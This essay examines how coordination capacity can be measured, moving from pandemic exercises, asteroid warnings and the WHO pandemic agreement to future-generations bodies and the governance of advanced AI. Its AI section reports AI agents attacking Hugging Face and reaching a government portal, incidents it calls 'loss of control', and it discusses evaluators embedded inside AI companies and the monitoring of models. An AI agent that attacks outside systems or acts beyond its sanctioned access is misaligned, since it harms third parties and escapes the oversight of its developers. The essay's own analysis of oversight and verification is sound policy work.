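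In an exercise, officials act out their response to an imagined emergency, which can reveal problems that a survey of documents would miss. Ledesma and colleagues found no significant link between mortality and the index's indicator for whether countries practise their plans, but their estimate was too uncertain to rule out a benefit. After they adjusted for income, the estimate was about as large as the one for the whole prevention category, with a much wider margin of error.

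Britain and the United States each ran a large pandemic exercise before Covid-19. In Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, about 950 people spent three days responding to an imagined influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and listed 22 detailed lessons. The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. Its scenario was an influenza virus from China that infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and states struggled to work out how to request supplies. The country also couldn't make enough protective equipment and medicine for itself.

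For the United States and Britain, the exercises were a better guide than the index. Officials finished a draft report on Crimson Contagion, the American exercise, in October 2019, the same month the index ranked the United States first in the world. Britain ranked second, three years after its exercise showed it was unready. When Covid-19 arrived, American agencies again argued over who was responsible, and both countries ran short of protective equipment.

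Britain had time to act on what it learned. Officials drafted emergency legislation, which became a basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. But Cygnus had also raised doubts about whether care homes could cope if hospitals moved patients into them, and in spring 2020 hospitals sent patients to care homes without testing them first. The public inquiry heard that the government had completed only 8 of the 22 lessons when the pandemic began. One reason was that ministers had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The United States had only about three months between the draft report and its first case, which was too little time to fix much.

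An exercise therefore gives two kinds of information: the faults that people found and the share that they later fixed. Suppose an exercise finds 80% of the serious faults in a plan, and officials fix 36% of those, which is about the British rate. They have removed 29% of the faults. A perfect exercise would raise that only to 36%, while fixing twice as many of the known faults would raise it to 58%. So it would make sense for governments to publish which lessons they have dealt with by a fixed date, then run the exercise again to check. (Officials who expect to face this test may start writing easier lessons, so outsiders should help to write them.)

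Exercises can also rehearse the wrong emergency. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion both simulated an influenza pandemic, and neither prepared officials for months of lockdown and mass testing. Alice, a smaller British exercise in 2016, used a coronavirus, and its participants discussed quarantine and contact tracing. Britain still based most of its plans on influenza, so in this case the scenario mattered less than what officials did afterwards.

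Cygnus and Crimson Contagion are also weak evidence about exercises in general, because people remember them for warnings that came true. Researchers would need to list all the large exercises from, say, 2010 to 2019 and the failures each one predicted, then count how many of those failures happened and how many serious failures nobody had predicted.

### An alarm under agreed rules

A real alarm sometimes tests a procedure without a disaster. In December 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to destroy a city. Astronomers soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

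Space agencies and observatories had already agreed what to do, after a United Nations committee recommended in 2013 that they form two groups. The first, the International Asteroid Warning Network, issues a warning if an object wider than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact. The second, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, starts considering missions to deflect an object if it could be wider than 50 metres and has more than a 1% chance of impact within 50 years.

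The estimated chance passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and the network issued its warning two days later. The mission group met in Vienna within about a week and decided to wait for more observations. The estimate peaked at about 3% on 18 February, then fell below 0.01% within a week.

That rise and fall was normal. Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere along a million-kilometre line that includes the Earth. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of impact is about 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and it still includes the Earth, the chance rises to 3.2%. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost zero. A threshold of 1% therefore produces many false alarms, which is acceptable because a warning takes little effort to issue and the extra observations are useful.

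The warning worked as planned, but the procedure dealt with only the easiest part of the problem. Governments didn't have to decide who would pay for a mission, or who would be liable if a spacecraft nudged the asteroid from one country's territory towards another's. Nobody had a reason to hide the asteroid, either. A government that reports an outbreak may face travel and trade bans, so a similar threshold for diseases would be harder to apply. Even so, the two days between crossing the threshold and issuing the warning are a clear measure of performance, and the network could compare them with the delay in its next alarm.

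### How fast could the world respond?

Response times are useful in health emergencies as well. In 2021 the G7 backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat. For comparison, Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December.

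The measured time to a COVID-19 vaccine depends on the start date. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019, declared an international emergency on 30 January and called it a pandemic on 11 March. From those dates, the vaccine took 337, 307 or 266 days. If the count starts at an official declaration, a delay in declaring the emergency makes the response look faster. The end date matters too, because most people in poor countries waited much longer for a dose than people in Britain did.

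The mission's secretariat publishes a research scorecard that tracks vaccines, treatments and tests for dangerous diseases, both existing and in development. The scorecard is useful between emergencies, but it measures readiness, not how quickly a promising vaccine would reach an outbreak or whether people would agree to take it.

Two outbreaks in Uganda come close to a repeated test. In September 2022 the country declared an outbreak of Sudan virus disease, a form of Ebola with no approved vaccine. The first trial doses arrived 79 days later, when too few cases remained to test them properly. Uganda declared another outbreak of the disease on 30 January 2025, and researchers began a vaccine trial in four days, partly because they already had doses in the country. Because the disease and many of the organisations involved were the same, this is unusually good evidence that capacity had grown.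 It doesn't show how quickly anyone could produce a vaccine against an unknown virus, for which no doses would be in storage.

### Agreeing before the next pandemic

Negotiating takes far longer. WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and the World Health Assembly, in which they all vote, adopted it on 20 May 2025. This took almost three and a half years, a year longer than planned. The United States, which had decided to leave WHO, wasn't part of the final deal.

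The agreement still isn't in force. Its members left one of the hardest issues to an annex, under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they have finished the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect.

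The negotiators have already missed one deadline. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, reports that the World Health Assembly of May 2026 gave them until the next Assembly, or until an earlier special session. After another round in July ended without a deal, Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* described the main dispute. Developed countries want users to be able to get genetic sequences anonymously, but developing countries would then have to share their data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines that companies make from it.

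This bargain is difficult because one side has to deliver first. Suppose a country loses 1 unit by sharing a sample, perhaps because others respond with travel bans, and gains 3 units from timely access to vaccines. It can expect to gain by sharing only if it thinks its chance of getting the vaccines is more than one in three. Once a sequence is public, a company can use it without giving anything back, so a promise to give something later may not be enough. A binding contract could raise the country's confidence, but anonymous access would make it hard to know which companies owed anything.

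Negotiators were still working on basic provisions in September, including what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what countries must do when they find one, and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Delegates told Third World Network, the advocacy group that published this account, that positions were getting closer. After the ninth round, in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave the May 2027 Assembly as the target. If member states meet it, almost five and a half years will have passed since the decision to negotiate, and countries will still need to ratify the agreement.

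As Fearon's model implies, the delay may only mean that governments expect the terms to last. The time from mandate to adoption is also a poor indicator on its own because it treats the agreement as complete in May 2025, although governments had postponed a central part of it. Researchers could learn more by separately recording how long governments take to adopt a full text, bring it into force, and share the first sample under its rules. They could then time how long the country that sent the sample waits for its vaccines.

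## Can one measure how much weight institutions give to the distant future?

Governments that respond well to this year's epidemic may still ignore a danger that will arrive in 2100. Measures of speed or preparedness wouldn't reveal this, so judging coordination capacity for long-run risks also requires knowing how far ahead institutions look. The easiest sign to find is an official body that represents future people, which several governments have set up.

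### The case for longer horizons

The philosophers John and MacAskill argue in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that future people will probably outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one, yet have almost no political representation. Elected officials usually plan two to five years ahead. Some know or care too little about the distant future to act on it, while rules such as frequent elections and budget estimates that stop after a few years discourage others. So even if a survey showed that officials care about the future, they might not be able to do much about it.

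John and MacAskill propose four reforms. Governments could fund independent research institutes that report on long-term trends. They could set up permanent assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to advise on behalf of future generations. They could require a "posterity impact statement" for any bill with significant effects beyond the next two to four years. Much later, they might give future generations their own upper house, with the power to block laws. Its members' pensions would depend on how their decisions turned out decades later.

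Impact statements would offer an unusually direct measure of an institution's time horizon. John and MacAskill want them to use a zero rate of pure time preference, which means not giving a harm less weight just because it comes later. At a rate of 3% a year, a harm 100 years away counts for about 1/19 as much as the same harm today, and one 200 years away for about 1/370. Researchers could compare the rates governments use. But a treasury may also discount future benefits because it expects people to be richer by then, and a low official rate has no effect if ministers ignore the calculation.

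The evidence that such bodies help mostly concerns the near future. The US Office of Technology Assessment wrote 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. In 1990, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Neither finding shows that Congress gave more weight to the distant future. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures is more relevant, because John and MacAskill credit it with making the civil service more willing to consider unlikely disasters.

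They also suspect that powerful bodies are still too partisan to survive a change of government. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. Two cases are very little evidence, and Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment even though it could only give advice. Still, a count of the bodies that exist today will miss the ones that tried to do more and didn't last.

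### Wales and Finland

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under an Act that covers 55 public bodies (Minnis, 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*).

| | Welsh Commissioner | Finnish Committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | An official whom ministers appoint for seven years | 17 members of parliament |
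| Powers | Reviews public bodies, which must take all reasonable steps to follow recommendations | Drafts parliament's reply to the government's report on the future; seldom handles bills |
| Budget | Roughly £1.5 million a year | A small secretariat within parliament's own budget |
| Clearest effect | Contributed to a new duty on public purchasing | Keeps up a regular exchange between government and parliament about the future |

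The Commissioner's legal powers look stronger, but they do not include fining a public body or overruling it. The Caerphilly Observer reported that Mick Antoniw, a former minister who helped to scrutinise the original bill, told a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that the Act risked becoming a "tick-box exercise". The budget of £1.5 million is also small for the job. It comes to about £27,000 for each of the 55 public bodies, less than it costs to employ one official.

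Most claims about the Commissioner's effects come from people with a stake in them. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A year of impact powering change* counts 492 occasions on which the office gave expert advice. It also reports that public bodies and ministers have accepted or adopted more than half of the recommendations in the office's 2025 report. The first figure measures activity rather than effect, and accepting a recommendation can mean very little. The Welsh Government's answer in the Senedd's *WQ98173* (2026) is more specific. It calls the Commissioner a leading contributor to the 2023 purchasing duty and says that a 2022 review led directly to a plan for reforming how the government applies the Act.

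The Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee found that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking, and that the Act lacks the power to hold them to account, according to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026). The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) notes that the committee also said the Commissioner and his team offer good value for money. Both judgements can be right, since a cheap office with weak powers may do its work well and still change little.

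The best-known decision in which the Commissioner took part shows how hard it is to assign credit. In 2019 the First Minister cancelled a £1 billion-plus motorway around Newport that the Commissioner had publicly opposed. The First Minister said he would have rejected it on cost alone, but also for its environmental harm even if the money had been available. The Commissioner may have influenced the second reason without changing the outcome.

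The Act's expansion to eight more bodies in 2024 makes a better test possible. Researchers could compare how far ahead those bodies planned and budgeted before and after they joined, and check whether bodies whose status stayed the same changed by as much. This would be much harder in Finland, because the Committee seldom amends bills and so leaves few traces in the law, and any influence it has on other members of parliament is mostly informal.

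### A declaration without targets

In September 2024, United Nations members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations without a vote, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. It covers everyone who doesn't exist yet but will eventually live on the planet, so its time horizon is about as long as a political text can have. But it isn't legally binding and sets no numerical targets. It only takes note of the Secretary-General's proposal for a special envoy for future generations. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow agreement, because a government can comply without doing anything new.

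The Declaration's firmest provision for follow-up is a high-level meeting to review progress, during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028. Reviewers will have to be careful about what they credit to the Declaration. The European Union's first commissioner for intergenerational fairness, for example, took office in December 2024, but the president of the European Commission had announced the post on 17 September, five days before the UN adopted the Declaration. The negotiations may have influenced her, but one can't tell from the dates. The reviewers could ask each government which laws, budget rules or methods of appraisal it has changed, and whether it was already planning those changes before 2024.

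### Judging countries by what they leave behind

Another approach ignores promises and looks at what countries pass on. Jamie McQuilkin first published the *Intergenerational Solidarity Index* in 2018, and a revised version, with data up to about 2018, appeared in Roman Krznaric's book *The Good Ancestor* in 2020. It scores 122 countries from 1 to 100, using three indicators in each of three dimensions:

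- **Environmental:** change in forest cover, economic output relative to carbon footprint, and the share of energy from renewable and nuclear sources.
- **Economic:** wealth inequality, the current account balance, and savings adjusted for things like the depletion of natural resources.
- **Social:** pupils per primary teacher, child mortality compared with what a country's income would predict, and how close the birth rate is to 1.8 children per woman.

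The Intergenerational Solidarity Index's *About the Index* explains how these combine. The score for each dimension is the ordinary average of its three indicators. The index then takes the geometric mean of the dimensions, so that a strong economy can't fully make up for a ruined environment, and applies a penalty for producing oil, gas and coal:

score = (environmental × economic × social)^(1/3) × (h/100)^0.1

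Here h is 100 for a country that produces no fossil fuels and 1 for a country that produces at least 1,000 gigajoules per person. The method page lists the maximum penalty as 33%, but the formula gives 37%, because 0.01^0.1 is about 0.63.

The published results don't fit either figure. Norway produces 1,650 gigajoules per person, so under the formula it could score no more than 63 even with perfect marks in every dimension, but its published score is 67.8. Its indicators give scores of roughly 83, 78 and 95 on the three dimensions, with a geometric mean of about 85, so the table seems to use a penalty of about 20%. With the stated penalty, Norway would score about 54 and drop from 26th place to below 50th. The index needs to be recalculated before anyone uses it to compare oil producers.

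Iceland ranks first with a score of 85.7, followed by Sweden and Nepal. The United Kingdom is 45th and the United States 62nd. These ranks have little obvious connection with whether a country has institutions for the future. Hungary is sixth, although most of the data come from after it lost its commissioner. Finland is 16th, and Singapore, with its Centre for Strategic Futures, is 41st. In the 2018 edition, countries whose constitutions mention future generations scored no better on average than the rest. Either such institutions make little difference or the index measures something else.

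The second explanation is at least partly right. The index defines intergenerational solidarity as investments or sacrifices "intended" to benefit future generations, but none of its indicators records intentions. Couples who have two children are not usually making a sacrifice for people in the distant future. Low child mortality and small classes benefit people who are already alive, so a government that cared only about those people would still want both. Iceland had the lowest score of the Nordic countries in the 2018 edition because its banking crisis had damaged its savings and current account. It now comes first, partly because the crisis has dropped out of the data. The method also changed between editions, and Icelanders are unlikely to have started caring much more about the distant future in those few years.

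People in poor countries emit less because they can afford less, which can also look like restraint. The online appendix to McQuilkin (2018), in *Doing Justice to the Future*, shows that the lowest-scoring tenth of countries averaged 81 out of 100 for carbon footprint, compared with 60 for the highest-scoring tenth. To correct for this, the revised index divides economic output by the footprint. The Carnegie Council's *The Right Social Policies Can Promote Intergenerational Ethics* describes a similar index for 29 OECD countries. That index uses child poverty, debt per child and ecological footprint, so it also mixes present welfare with provision for the future.

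In the index's defence, forests and savings are harder to fake than a declaration, and future people will care more about what they inherit than about why they inherit it. McQuilkin also considered using the discount rates that governments apply to public spending, which would come much closer to measuring concern for the future, but too few countries had data. For existential risk, the more serious problem is that a country could score 100 while building nuclear weapons or running careless laboratories, because none of the ten indicators covers either.

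### Forecasts that take decades to check

Officials who care about the future can still misjudge it. The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is (f − o)², where f is the probability a forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an official says there is a 70% chance that governments will finish the annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement by May 2027. If they do, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If they don't, it is 0.7², or 0.49. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the official believes 70%, saying so gives an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% gives 0.25.

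Good scores on questions about the next year or two are weak evidence of accuracy over decades, partly because small errors accumulate. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a forecaster says 1%. The forecaster's expected Brier score for a one-year forecast is only 0.0001 worse than a perfect forecaster's, and distinguishing the two reliably would take about 3,000 independent forecasts of this kind. Over 50 years, the true chance of at least one disaster is 64%, but the forecaster's yearly figure implies only 39%. A government relying on that forecaster could badly underinvest in prevention.

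Short-range and long-range forecasting may also require different skills. Over one year, a forecaster can do well by assuming that most things will stay the same, but over fifty years that assumption often fails. Tetlock's experts already struggled at five years. Long-range forecasts also take decades to check. Institutions can start by publishing forecasts for 2050 with intermediate ones for 2030 and 2040. Early misses would reveal some errors while people still had time to correct them.

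### Which institutions matter, and how much?

The Effective Institutions Project, which works to improve decision-making in powerful organisations, judges decisions by how people make them, because luck has too much influence on results. It looks for accurate judgements, but also for behaviour that matches an institution's stated goals, effort in proportion to a decision's importance, and a wide range of promising options. It also considers it an improvement to make an institution's goals more altruistic, so its approach isn't value-neutral in Vaintrob's sense.

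The Effective Institutions Project uses two models to connect decisions to outcomes. One evaluates a particular reform by its benefits, risks and costs. Its example is a 2019 vote in Zürich that roughly doubled the city's development aid, to about $8 million a year, and required officials to consider cost-effectiveness. The median estimate is 1,600 wellbeing-adjusted years of life for every $100,000 spent on the campaign for the reform, compared with 400 for giving cash to poor people and 4,000 for preventing malaria. Estimates for the campaign range from 40 to 10,000, so it might have been much better or worse than either alternative.

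The other model sets a rough upper limit on what anyone could gain by improving an institution. For the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it starts with the chance of each kind of existential catastrophe this century and the share of that chance the agency could influence. These are the highest estimates:

| | Chance this century | FDA's share | Risk that depends on the FDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
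| Pandemics | 3% | 5% | 0.15 percentage points |
| Collapse of the food system | 1% | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Everything else | 16% | 0.1% | 0.016 |
| **Total** | | | **0.171** |

The Effective Institutions Project guesses that reformers could remove 60% of this risk and that half of the improvement would happen without them, so their work would reduce the risk by about 0.05 percentage points. With the lowest estimates, the table's total would be 0.00001, about 17,000 times smaller than the one shown. The project considers a reduction of 0.0001 to 0.001 points more likely. But it also says that the chance of the FDA determining humanity's fate is more plausibly about 1 in 10,000. Removing 60% of that and halving the result gives a reduction of 0.003 points, three times the top of the project's likely range.

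These numbers are too uncertain to show whether the FDA is more important than a similar agency, and the project warns against treating them as precise. They can show that the guess that matters most is the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic, for which the estimates run from 0.0002% to 3%, a factor of 15,000. The estimates of the FDA's share of that risk run from 0.1% to 5%, a factor of only 50. The model leaves out how a better decision at the FDA would prevent a catastrophe, which someone would have to work out before choosing a reform.

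### Would longer horizons change the long run?

Some effective altruists doubt that reforms meant to make institutions plan further ahead would affect the long run more than other reforms. Any institution that lasts will affect the future, whether or not its designers planned for it. People also know much more about what makes government work well over five years than over five hundred. Reducing corruption or improving elections might therefore do as much for future generations as appointing someone to represent them.

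One reply is that the interests of present and future people sometimes conflict. An honest, competent and popular government could please today's voters by spending the country's pension savings, and better elections might encourage it to. John and MacAskill's reforms are meant for cases like this. It is unclear how common such cases are, and for many existential risks the conflict may be small, because people alive today also want to avoid a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

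Much depends on how long each reform lasts. Suppose an anti-corruption law makes a government's long-term decisions 2% better for 50 years, while a commissioner's office makes them 10% better but lasts only five years, as Israel's did. The law would do twice as much good. If the office lasted 25 years, it would do two and a half times as much good as the law. Nobody has measured either percentage, but historians could at least study what happened to long-term decisions in Israel, Hungary and the US Congress after each lost its body for the future, and whether any of the changes that body made lasted.

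## Which indicators track coordination over advanced AI?

Coordination over advanced AI involves companies as well as governments, and it may have to work within a few years. The choice of indicators depends on what these actors should coordinate on, and people who worry about AI have meant two different things by coordination.

### Safer development or less development

Wei Dai, who had asked why human coordination ability seems so close to what AI safety requires, noticed a difference between AI governance researchers and technical researchers after reading a small sample of unpublished documents by the governance researchers. Those researchers all seemed to assume that developers could make advanced AI both safe and competitive at a reasonable cost. On that assumption, the coordination problem is to stop developers from gaining a lead by spending too little on safety. Discussion among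 technical researchers suggested that perhaps no feasible amount of spending would be enough, in which case the world would at some point have to slow, limit or stop development.

Deterring companies from breaking a pause in AI development is much harder than deterring them from neglecting safety. Suppose five equal companies share 100 units of yearly profit. A company that neglects safety might save 2 units, while a company that keeps developing when the other four pause might take most of the market and gain 60. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty just above 4 units deters the neglect. Deterring a company from breaking the pause takes more than 120 units, which exceeds the whole industry's yearly profit. The gain from breaking the pause also grows with the number of rivals who keep it.

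Safety budgets, test results and published safeguards are therefore useful indicators for the first task but poor ones for the second. High values could even be a sign of weaker coordination, since a developer with excellent safeguards might be the least willing to stop. Wei Dai asked whether some safety work might make global coordination harder by making the risk look smaller or the gains from acting alone look larger.

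One participant in that discussion put the chance of extreme cooperation at about 5% and was happy for many governance researchers to work on more likely measures, partly to build credibility. That seems a sensible use of their time, but it means the field of AI governance can grow without making a joint halt more likely.

Researchers' public statements may also be a biased guide to how many of them think a halt is necessary. Wei Dai knew of someone who had left an AI safety organisation partly because they had come to think the problem was too hard. Another researcher admitted privately to having little idea how their work would lead to safe, competitive AI, but had apparently never published that doubt. An anonymous survey would avoid some of this bias.

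### Does stopping get harder with time?

People on the same forum have also debated whether an agreement to delay would be easier to reach sooner or later. One argument for acting sooner is that computing gets cheaper every year, so more groups can afford to build advanced AI and each of them has to agree. Cheaper computing would change little, though, if today's hardware is already enough and only the ideas are missing. A second argument for acting sooner is that impressive demonstrations raise the expected reward and attract new competitors. One participant thought that if the White House shared the leading laboratories' view of AI, it wouldn't hesitate to start a second Manhattan Project.

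The main argument on the other side is that more people come to accept the danger. An agreement is easier to reach if everyone believes they all lose when anyone builds an unsafe system. Better computer security would help too, because a developer that paused would worry less about a rival stealing its work. Better surveillance could make cheating easier to catch, unless methods of hiding it improve faster.

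Both trends have since appeared. The debate began in about 2019, when its author was fairly confident that if anyone built such a system within a year, it would be DeepMind. By September 2026, six American companies were prominent enough to sign a White House accord on advanced AI, and China was competing with all of them. Acceptance of the danger has also grown. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, notes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that leaders of the top AI companies called that September for "pacing the frontier" of development. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi Jinping said in November that AI must always remain under human control.

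Growth in the number of AI developers can offset the effect of wider acceptance of the danger. If two developers each have an independent 60% chance of joining a pause, the chance that both join is 36%. If wider acceptance raises each developer's chance to 90% but the number of developers grows to eight, the chance that all of them join is 43%. With ten developers, it is 35%, slightly below the original 36%.

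Nobody has good estimates of either number, and accepting a danger doesn't make a government willing to give up an advantage. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Donald Trump agreed to an AI alert system with Xi in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The debate's participants also left out the possibility that a serious accident could change everyone's willingness at once. Survival would then depend on how bad the first such accident was, as in the toy model of risks with random difficulty.

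### Are companies keeping their promises?

A simple indicator for AI is the share of dated, checkable promises that companies keep. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, all of them signatories, so about 60% of the 20 signatories had published a policy, which was the easiest part of the commitment.

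In that figure, a vague framework counts the same as a strict one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, does assess quality in its AI Safety Index, for which outside experts grade leading companies in several areas. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade was C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The index is more useful for the first task than the second because it grades companies one at a time. All of them could earn an A for their safeguards even if none would be willing to stop if the others did.

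Companies can also make their record look better by withdrawing promises. A company that has made ten promises and broken two has kept 80% of them, but if it deletes those two from its policy before anyone checks, its record looks perfect. Anyone compiling this indicator should keep the original list and count withdrawals separately.

For example, in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition is understandable for one company, but it couldn't produce a joint pause if every company adopted it. At most the leader would pause, and it could start again once the others caught up.

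Yet six months after the pledge was withdrawn, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Because a company may break its promises or show restraint without having promised to, an indicator based on promises should be paired with one based on behaviour.

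### How soon do outsiders hear about incidents?

Governments and other companies can't respond to a dangerous incident until they know about it, so the delay before disclosure is a useful measure of detection. This delay includes the time the developer takes to notice the incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone.

An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and the government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. Another case came to light much faster, mostly because the victim noticed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI and two outside organisations published detailed reports on 26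 August.

| Hugging Face incident | Days after the attack ended |
| --- | --- |
| Victim discloses the attack | 3 |
| OpenAI traces it to its own agents | 7 |
| Detailed reports appear | 44 |

The delay was 3, 7 or 44 days depending on which event one counts, so comparisons need a fixed definition. The best definition for coordination is probably the time from the incident until the affected party or a responsible authority knows about it. Counting from when the developer discovers the incident rewards companies that don't look very hard, although it seems fairer to the developer. A company that takes 80 days to notice an incident and 4 to report it would score better than one that notices in a day and reports in 10.

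The most serious weakness of the average disclosure delay is that it leaves out incidents that are still secret. Suppose ten incidents happen on the same day. Companies disclose four of them, after 15, 25, 35 and 45 days, and the other six are still secret after 200. The average delay for the known incidents is 30 days, but the median for all ten is more than 200. If a company later discloses one of the other six, the average will jump, making companies look less open even though they have disclosed more.

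ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The count is an allegation, and a court may count differently. But if it is roughly right, nobody can infer how long disclosure normally takes from the few incidents with public dates. The lawsuit also gives other companies a reason to hide incidents, unless the law punishes hiding an incident more harshly than the incident itself.

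### What could inspectors check now?

Verification matters most for the second task, because a developer that pauses loses a lot if others secretly continue. Verification readiness is how much of a future agreement inspectors could check with what is available today. It's easiest to assess by asking what inspectors would need to establish.

| What inspectors need to know | Possible check | Readiness |
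| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images and power use | Works now for the largest sites |
| Who has the chips | Sales records and site visits | Partial, because of smuggling, remote rental and new chipmakers |
| What the chips are doing | Features built into chips, or monitoring devices attached to them | Mostly unbuilt or untested |
| How a developer handles risks | Evaluators on site, interviews, whistleblowers | Began on a small scale in 2026 |

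*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance at sites with thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against determined attempts to defeat them.

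Several independent methods would make up for each other's weaknesses. If each of the six had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have about a 95% chance. The three that rely on people would have a 78% chance without any new hardware. But these figures hold only if the methods fail independently, and a government that can intimidate one whistleblower can probably intimidate others.

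Large training runs are easier to find than small ones. A run that needs 10²⁶ calculations, on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice, would take 30,000 chips a little over three months. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw about 42 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But if better methods cut the necessary calculations to a third every year, after three years the same run would need about 1,100 chips and less than 2 megawatts. The rate of improvement is only an assumption, but with any steady improvement, an inspectorate designed for today's data centres would gradually miss more of the training runs it was meant to find.

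Chip sales have a similar problem. Chinese companies can rent computing power in overseas data centres, so knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in such data centres, to preserve an American advantage rather than to verify a treaty. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the American chips they are allowed to buy, as they try to develop their own. He thinks they are many years behind, though he has an interest in saying so. If they succeed, records of American chip sales will be much less useful for checking a US–China agreement.

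### Evaluators inside the companies

Checks that rely on people made the most visible progress in late 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

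Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also be dangerous while only the company's staff are using it, and many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs. These are good arguments for access, although they come from an organisation that wanted to become an embedded evaluator and has since become one.

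The two companies kept their promises to different degrees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, listed Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
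| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | A defined topic for each assessor |
| Access to tools | Broadly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Whatever OpenAI agrees each assessment needs |
| Talking to staff | As with a colleague, except on customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Limited, and at least one assessor must involve OpenAI before talking in depth with staff who lack prior approval |
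| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can redact a few defined kinds of information | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) report that METR has six people at Anthropic and may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for the state and a bank can't make them leave, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

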